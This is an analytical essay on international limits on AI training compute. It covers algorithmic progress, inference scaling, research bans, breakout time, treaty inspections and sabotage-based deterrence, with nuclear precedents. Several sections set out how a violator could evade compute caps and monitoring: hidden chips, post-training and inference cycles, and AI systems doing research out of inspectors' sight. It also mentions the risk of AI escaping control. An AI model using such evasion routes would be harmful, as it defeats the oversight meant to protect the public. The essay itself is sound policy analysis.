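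The catch-up rate shows how soon a small firm could match a model that exists today. A secret project seeking a dangerous ability that no model yet had would have nobody to copy, so a rate nearer 3x or 6x is probably a better guide there.

All these rates also come from years when the largest training runs grew about fourfold annually. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that this growth, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most of the measured progress. Some innovations save a larger share of the compute in large runs than in small ones. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary from MIT's FutureTech group, such innovations account for most of the past decade's gains. Most of the innovations the group tested help equally at every size, and together they reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.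 If that is right, a cap on the size of runs would itself slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some doubtful assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold, which is a reason for caution about every figure here.

### What happens to a limit of 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a capability needs 10^24 FLOP of training today. The table shows how much it would need after three years, and how long that training run would take on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation. This is the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. The last column shows how long it would take for GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, which now need about 5×10^26 FLOP, to come within the 10^24 FLOP limit.

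| Fall in compute needed each year | Needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Until Astra's level needs only 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.7×10^22 FLOP | 67 days | 5.7 years |
| 6x | 4.6×10^21 FLOP | 8 days | 3.5 years |
| 16x | 2.4×10^20 FLOP | 11 hours | 2.2 years |
| 60x | 4.6×10^18 FLOP | 12 minutes | 1.5 years |

None of these training runs would need a declared cluster after three years. At the 3x rate, the developer would still need permission because the run exceeds 10^22 FLOP, but inspectors would not see the cluster. At the faster rates, the developer would not need permission either.

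The exemption for small clusters would fail well before then. Today 16 H100s would need five years for the run. After about 17 months of progress at 3x a year, 11 months at 6x or 7 months at 16x, they could finish it within a year. A fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, with a fixed exemption, would hold back today's 10^24-level capabilities for a year or two at most, and today's frontier capabilities for longer, perhaps two to six years. How long it would hold back dangerous capabilities depends on how much compute they need, which nobody knows.

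### Improving a model without a large training run

A developer can also start from a model that someone else has trained. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's draft would let developers use up to 10^23 FLOP to train it further, about 2% of the original compute, while keeping what it had already learnt.

That 2% can improve a model substantially. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reports that teaching models to reason step by step improved their scores on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. But more post-training does not always help this much. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that xAI used roughly 10^26 FLOP on post-training for Grok 4 without a clear leap in performance.

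Once a model can reason, its user can improve its answers by letting it work longer. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 because its user spends 10,000 times as much compute on inference.

Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme, checked Ord's argument against public test results. To score 70% on a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,300 tokens (word fragments), while those trained with 10^24 used 1.6 million. He describes this as 25 times as many tokens for a tenfold reduction in training compute, though the ratio of his two figures is only about 14. Ord's example works out at about 22 times as many for each tenfold reduction, so their estimates broadly agree.

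Ruiloba Portilla and Ord differ more on how far a user can make up for less training compute by generating more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number. Ord accepts that such plateaus exist but expects developers to keep raising the number of tokens at which they occur, and Ruiloba Portilla's data show that the useful number has generally grown. The data are limited and don't cover generating many answers and keeping the best. They suggest that extra tokens are unlikely for now to match a thousandfold increase in training compute, but could realistically match a tenfold one. It would be prudent to assume that a cap of 10^24 FLOP permits the performance of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

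Someone who needs only a few answers could easily afford a 25-fold increase in running costs that would ruin a chatbot business with millions of customers. Scher cites research in which language models found working cyberattacks for about $24 each. At 25 times the price, an attack would cost about $600.

Ord is also concerned about a cycle that could turn inference into training. A developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and then repeats this with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learnt the board game Go this way. It became far stronger than any human player over 40 days and 29 million games against itself, and it could play at a professional level without searching ahead. Nobody has publicly shown that the cycle works as well for language models, and Ord thinks it might stall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe the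 cycle in his data either, but he found that the cost of running models through one set of tests was falling about 73-fold a year, which makes the answers needed for the cycle much cheaper to produce.

Ord suggests that regulators could set a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or test models with a large inference budget before deciding how to treat them. Both ideas would make the rules more complicated, and testing would still happen only after training.

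### Lowering the threshold

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. If efficiency improves 3x a year, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 3.7×10^22 FLOP in three years. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate. A threshold of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three.

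If the compute needed for training fell sixfold each year, the exemption would cover only 7% of an H100 after three years, about as much as each volunteer's machine contributed to the training run that Pluralis organised over the internet. Governments would then have to monitor gaming computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

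The enforcer would also have to know how far methods had advanced, which is hard when progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as about two years of ordinary progress. If a secret project made a similar discovery, the limit would be far too high, and nobody outside the project would know.

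Lowering the threshold can keep a compute limit useful for a few years if training methods improve at the slower estimated rates. If they improve more than tenfold a year, the threshold would soon have to be so low that it covered clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

### Restricting research

MIRI's draft would ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months.

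Controlling chips would not be enough to stop the research that makes training cheaper. A member of the MIRI team cites early evidence that about two-thirds of the recent innovations studied used less computing power than 16 H100s, and a similar share needed less than 10^22 FLOP for their experiments. Even perfect chip controls at the draft's thresholds would have blocked only about a third of them.

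Developers still have to find out whether an idea works at full size, and the draft could restrict this step more effectively. Its list of approved methods for runs above 10^22 FLOP would start with all the major known ones, so anything new in a developer's code would be evidence of forbidden research. A researcher could invent a method on a small cluster but could not test it at scale on monitored chips. This would be a serious obstacle if the largest gains appear only in large runs, as the MIT work suggests, although a state with 10,000 hidden chips could run the tests on those.

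The other checks concern people. Auditors from the United States and China could work inside companies that used to do AI research, to confirm that the companies had switched to building products with existing models. Every American nuclear power plant already has two resident government inspectors. Inspectors could also interview AI researchers regularly.

Interviews are practical only if progress depends on few people. The notes to MIRI's draft estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to progress probably numbers in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. One member of the MIRI team guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, progress on frontier methods would fall to about a third of its present speed. Three years would then bring only as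 much progress as one year does now. If the present rate is 3x a year, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would still need about 3.3×10^23 FLOP after those three years. The guess is very uncertain, and it assumes that nobody would replace the 500 researchers.

A secret programme that hired several of these people might attract attention, because their colleagues would notice them leave. But *The Closing Window* warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state unwilling to open its military data centres may be just as unwilling to open its classified research.

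### Objections to restricting research

The MIRI team admits that it has not yet precisely defined the research it would ban. Doing so would be difficult, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. If Epoch AI is right that better data explain most of the progress, the ban would also have to cover ways of selecting and cleaning data, which many ordinary businesses work on. A definition broad enough to avoid large gaps would also ban a great deal of harmless work.

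Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it only as necessary. They compare their ban to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but the comparison is weaker for AI because far more people work on it and they are used to publishing freely. They also accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, but answer that the present race is more likely to concentrate power. That is a reason to prefer their plan, though a government could still abuse the tracking.

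Interviews and auditors would achieve much less if AI systems did the research. A model that could improve training methods would not need a visa or have colleagues who could report it, and its owner could run many copies on chips that the agreement allows for inference. Inspectors would also have to monitor inference on any cluster large enough to run the model, and *The Closing Window* says that running it might take only a few chips. This is the most serious of the three objections, because better drafting could reduce the other two but could not get rid of a model that can do research.

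### Choosing the limit by breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. One proposal, published before the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, would set an AI limit in the same way. Governments would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded violator would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one, then set the limit low enough to give others time to respond.

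A rough calculation shows what affects that time. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 5×10^27 FLOP with today's methods, ten times as much as GPT-6 Astra's training run. A violator with hidden chips would finish soonest by waiting for methods to improve before training, so the table gives the shortest total time for waiting and training.

| Fall in compute needed each year | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
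|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | 4 years |
| 1.4x (a third of the pace of 3x) | 10 years | 3.7 years |
| 3x | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 6x | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 9x | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |

The starting figure of 5×10^27 is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. Slower research makes the limit last years longer when the hidden stock of chips is small, but adds much less time when the stock is large, so research restrictions and chip counts work best together.

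The argument for a low limit is that developers can use AI models to build better ones. If the permitted models let a violator's researchers work twice as fast, annual progress rises from 3x to 9x, and the project with 10,000 chips needs 2.5 years instead of 4.3. Even if the permitted models are harmless in themselves, they may speed up a violator enough to leave too little warning. Delaying the limit also shortens the warning, because the best existing model keeps improving until the limit takes effect.

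The September proposal recommends setting a limit that is expected to last two to three years, so that it would probably still last one year even if that estimate were much too high. Governments could allow stronger models if they also allowed fewer chips, and they would tighten the rules if someone leaked a better training method. The proposal's author believes AI could automate its own development within one or two years at the current pace, and would therefore destroy the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's most advanced models.

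Destroying existing models would be hard to verify. *The Closing Window* calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, because ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips and the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A country that kept a secret copy would gain an advantage over every country that deleted its own. It is therefore much easier to set a limit above existing models than below them, and the best time to set a low limit is before anyone trains a stronger model.

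Under a low limit, people would give up medical, scientific and commercial benefits from models that might have been safe, and companies would lose much of what they had invested. The rules would cover more developers, and more of them would have a reason to cheat. A low limit also gives little protection if a government openly seizes its declared data centres, since a million H100s could perform 5×10^27 FLOP in less than five months.

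Breakout time is also much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Inspectors could weigh Iran's enriched uranium and count its centrifuges, but nobody can say how far a given model is from a dangerous one. *The Closing Window* argues that governments should act early because this uncertainty means they may pass a point of no return without noticing. That is a good reason to prepare early and leave a wide margin, but it is less help in choosing a specific limit. A cautious government could cite the same uncertainty to call almost any limit too high, and a government that wanted to continue could reply that nobody had shown the next model to be dangerous.

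## What could be done about a violator or a state that refuses to join?

Governments that disagree about how much training is dangerous may also disagree about whether someone has broken the limit they settled on. An agreement therefore needs a way to decide whether a suspected violation occurred, and a response that works before the violator succeeds. Past attempts to stop nuclear programmes offer some evidence about which responses work, but most of those attempts targeted countries much weaker than the United States or China.

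### From a suspicion to an inspection

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any party can accuse another. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Executive Council can have the Technical Body gather documents and hold closed technical sessions, or it can order a challenge inspection.

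The Council needs credible information and a consensus to order an inspection. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search any people and vehicles that leave, since a few lorries could carry away the chips. The host and the accuser must both approve the inspectors, so the Technical Body keeps lists of approved people to avoid disputes when inspectors arrive.

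No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. That would be enough to check the 18 suspect sites left in the earlier example, but not to search thousands of ordinary businesses for small clusters.

### Who can rule against a great power

If a government refuses to admit inspectors, the usual next step is to refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. A resolution needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it. A permanent member can veto action against itself, so the Council could not punish the United States or China without that country's consent. It can also use its veto to protect a partner, as Russia did in March 2024 when it ended the work of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

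MIRI's draft has the same weakness, because its Council decides by consensus. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the idea from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a fifteen-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto, so eight votes could send inspectors into a Chinese or American military base. Majority voting would be more effective than consensus if both countries accepted it, but it gives them a strong reason not to sign.

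The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a compromise in which a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could stop chip deliveries automatically in the same way, but other governments would still have to enforce the stop.

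### How much evidence is enough

Evidence that justifies an inspection may be far too weak to justify an air strike. Let p be the chance that a suspicion is correct, B the benefit of acting if it is, and W the harm of acting if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × W

which means that p must be greater than W / (W + B). Suppose that stopping a real violation is worth 100 units. If a mistaken inspection does 5 units of harm, inspectors should go in once the chance of a violation passes about 5%. If a mistaken air strike does 900 units of harm, the attacker should be at least 90% sure.

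These numbers are invented, and governments would disagree about the real ones. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone might put B at 90,000, and the same formula would then justify bombing on a suspicion of 1%. MIRI's draft sets no standard of proof for the use of force beyond "credible evidence", so each government would apply its own.

Refusing an inspection is also evidence of a violation, but how strong it is depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose the initial probability of a violation is 5% and nine in ten guilty governments would refuse. If only one in ten innocent governments would refuse, a refusal raises the probability to 32%. If half of them would refuse, to protect military secrets, it rises only to 9%. Confidential inspection methods therefore make a refusal more incriminating, because innocent governments have less reason to refuse.

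### Responding before breakout

Counting from the first breach, the agreement works only if

time to detect + time to judge + time to respond < breakout time

The table applies this to a violator trying to match GPT-6 Astra's training compute, or to exceed it tenfold. The detection times are assumptions.

| What the violator does | Time needed | Assumed time to detect | Time left to judge and respond |
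|---|---|---|---|
| Matches Astra on 10,000 hidden H100s | 4 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Matches Astra on 100,000 hidden H100s | 145 days | 90 days | 55 days |
| Matches Astra on a million H100s seized openly | 14 days | 1 day | 13 days |
| Exceeds Astra tenfold on the same million | 145 days | 1 day | 144 days |

Under MIRI's draft, the accused has up to five days to explain itself and one more to admit inspectors. Even if the Council decided instantly, that would leave a week in the third case to inspect the site and stop the training. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before using force, but accept that the five-day limit may have to be shorter.

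Governments can save time by agreeing in advance how they will respond to each breach, though a fixed response leaves less room to correct a mistake. A lock on new chips that needs regular approval from several governments could save more time. Scher and colleagues mention this option but leave it out of the draft. If a country broke the agreement, the others would withhold approval and its locked chips would stop working. This would shorten the response to a seized data centre from weeks to days or hours, provided the country could not remove the locks, but it would not affect older chips without them.

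### Prosecution, chip embargoes and sanctions

A company is the easiest violator to stop if its own government wants to stop it. The government can order cloud providers to close the company's accounts, cut the power, seize the chips and prosecute the managers. MIRI's draft requires penalties severe enough to deter forbidden research, and cites a 1946 American law that punishes unauthorised disclosure of nuclear secrets with fines and prison. Small fines would not be enough, because a large company could pay them and carry on. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, about the price of 33 H100s.

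If a party violates the treaty, the Council can demand more monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Cutting off access to rented chips works immediately, but only against a country that depends on foreign cloud providers. An embargo on new chips is slow because the old ones keep running for years.

Economic sanctions are also slow. They could matter in the first row of the table, where two years remain, but in the other rows they would probably come too late, unless the threat of sanctions had already deterred the violation. They would also hurt the countries imposing them, especially if the target were China or the United States.

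### Sabotage and force in the MIRI draft

Article XII of the draft allows what it calls Protective Actions against anyone who is developing superintelligence, or is about to. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Governments should first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies.

Several conditions are meant to prevent abuse. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical. The attacker may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. It must publish its target, its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

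Governments can act without prior permission because the Council reviews each action afterwards. The consensus rule would presumably let the United States or China block criticism of its own attack. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit right to use force is central to deterrence, and that spelling out its limits makes misuse less likely. The draft bases this right on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

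### What past enforcement achieved

The table sets out five attempts to stop a nuclear programme.

| Case | Action | Delay | What the programme did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor before it began operating | Disputed | Turned to secret uranium enrichment |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor that was nearly finished | Apparently permanent | No known attempt to rebuild |
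| Stuxnet, Iran, around 2010 | Malware damaged centrifuges, reportedly an American and Israeli operation | Estimates from a few months to two years | Replaced the machines and kept enriching |
| North Korea, since 2006 | UN sanctions after its first nuclear test | No reliable estimate | Five more tests by 2017, and a new enrichment plant |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel, then the United States, bombed nuclear sites | Official American estimates from a few months to two years | Restricted inspections |

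The bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is the clearest example of a strike that drove a nuclear programme underground. Iraq never regained the reactor, but it then built up the hidden programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war. Historians disagree about whether the reactor would have produced a bomb, since foreign technicians and inspectors were watching it. The bombing may therefore have delayed Iraq very little, or even strengthened its determination. Iraq still had no bomb a decade later, but its defeat in the war, not the strike, ended the programme.

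Israel's attack on **Al-Kibar** worked much better. Syria seems to have had a single reactor and little ability to replace it without foreign help. Israel also kept quiet about the attack for years, which made it easier for Syria's leaders not to retaliate. Syria cleared the ruins and allowed inspectors to visit once, in 2008.

Stuxnet damaged equipment without killing anyone. However, *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay by David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The same share of damage would delay a training run only slightly. If a run would take 145 days on 100,000 H100s and sabotage destroyed 11% of them on the first day, it would take 163 days. To stretch the run to four years, an attacker would have to destroy 90% of the chips that day.

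Sanctions on North Korea did not stop its weapons programme. The country had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that outsiders had not seen before. Sanctions may have slowed the programme by making parts harder to buy, but nobody can measure how fast it would have moved without them.

The results of the 2025 strikes on Iran are still uncertain. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The strikes destroyed equipment, but inspectors also lost much of their knowledge of the programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could then no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The confrontation also continued, and in March 2026, during a further conflict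 with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

In 1998, the United States and Britain bombed suspected weapons sites in Iraq because Iraq was obstructing inspections. The inspectors left before the bombing and did not return for four years.

On this record, force can delay a programme by months or years, and it works best against a single site that the owner cannot replace. Under a training cap, hidden chips might be harder to replace than centrifuges were. Iran could make more centrifuges, but few countries could make replacements for advanced chips if inspectors controlled the factories. Force works less well against software, because a developer who keeps a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere can resume training on any chips that survive. If training has finished, bombing the data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored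 elsewhere.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The best response is a threat that works without being carried out. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to make such threats with or without a treaty. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, neither side would try to dominate the world through AI, because each would know that a rival who saw the attempt would sabotage the project before it finished.

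The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missiles, and finally to targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at each step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds corrupting a model during training and destroying chip supply chains to the list, and suggests that countries may end up in this situation by default.

Deterrence by denial persuades a government that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens it with further losses, such as sanctions or attacks on other targets. In the earlier deterrence formula, denial raises p, the chance that others stop the project in time, and punishment raises L, the violator's loss if they do. If success is worth 99 times the cost of the project, denial alone has to be 99% likely to work, but a further penalty of ten times the project's cost lowers that to 90%.

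Denial alone is therefore a weak deterrent when the prize is very large. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and a colleague quote this objection.

Punishment may come too late if a violator has already built AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still strike back, but the paper assumes that the first country to control AGI would dominate all others, so none could punish it. That assumption may be too strong. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even very advanced AI probably could not disable a whole nuclear arsenal,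 and that dozens of warheads might survive.

### Abecassis's conditions and his revision

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
2. Others can see when someone crosses it.
3. They can say clearly where it is.
4. They have the means to carry out their threat.
5. They seem willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the expected gain.
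7. The government they want to deter takes costs and benefits into account.

One critic finds the red line the weakest part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. But companies automate research gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to attack, and by the time a company has clearly crossed the line it may be too late. Foreign governments would also struggle to tell when a company had crossed it. MAIM's supporters want to use the threat of sabotage to win inspection rights, but a government needs something like those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe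 than the theory requires.

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both but never halted either.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections leave months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They add that leading projects need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have poor security, and that improving protection would take money and time away from research. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power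 grid. That example is weak, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. They are more convincing when they make the more modest claim that the threat of sabotage could slow a race and push governments towards inspections.

Abecassis would keep the threats but move the red line much earlier, to when a country makes advanced chips or gathers many chips in data centres. Other countries can observe both more easily than the automation of research, and an attack at that stage leaves more time for a second attempt. Countries would give up some benefits of advanced AI, as they would under a training cap. His revision would therefore make MAIM close to a way of enforcing a cap.

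### False accusations and nuclear escalation

Governments have attacked on bad evidence. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. It never publicly proved that the factory had made nerve gas. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that did not exist. AI data centres, like drug factories, have many innocent uses, and a state that wanted to cripple a rival's industry could exaggerate its suspicions.

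Attacking a nuclear power is far more dangerous. None of the strikes in the table hit a country that already had nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if the US government expected that, it could ignore their threats to attack. They add that governments now regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and that this would have to change before anyone took such threats seriously.

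Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that agreed steps and regular communication would reduce that danger. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an unmanaged race. It is less useful for a treaty, whose members would have to decide whether responding to a particular breach was worth the risk of war.

Two RAND proposals would reduce the temptation to attack first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, so that a rival gains less from reaching AGI first or from attacking. Both proposals are less useful if the main fear is that the AI itself will escape control, rather than that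 a rival will become too powerful, because a loss of control would endanger a country even if its rival never meant to attack.

### States that stay outside

A treaty cannot bind countries that have not joined, but a cap would fail if one of them trained a model above it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

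The proposals would start by denying outsiders AI chips and the machines for making them, and by cracking down on smuggling. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let only members run supervised AI facilities or own chips that might otherwise contribute to superintelligence. The proposals would also encourage members to spy on suspicious projects abroad. Article XII applies to outsiders as well as members, but its promise not to retaliate binds only members, so an outsider would be free to retaliate.

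Most countries would have a strong reason to join because they cannot make advanced chips. If they stayed out, they would lose access to useful AI and gain little. Scher and colleagues propose also offering members security benefits and access to shared computing. The offer is less attractive to a country with its own chip industry or a powerful protector. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

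A country could also join, learn how the inspections work and then leave. During the draft's twelve-month notice period, it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. But unless the other members could enforce this requirement, the country could seize its chips on the day it gave notice and finish a very large training run well before the year was up.

Threats work poorly on a government that expects an attack whether or not it complies. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. North Korea has cited this as a reason to keep its own weapons. In June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States. A government deciding whether to put its chips under foreign supervision would remember both cases, so it would probably want guarantees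 that the other members could not easily withdraw, such as a continuing supply of chips or control over some of the shared data centres.
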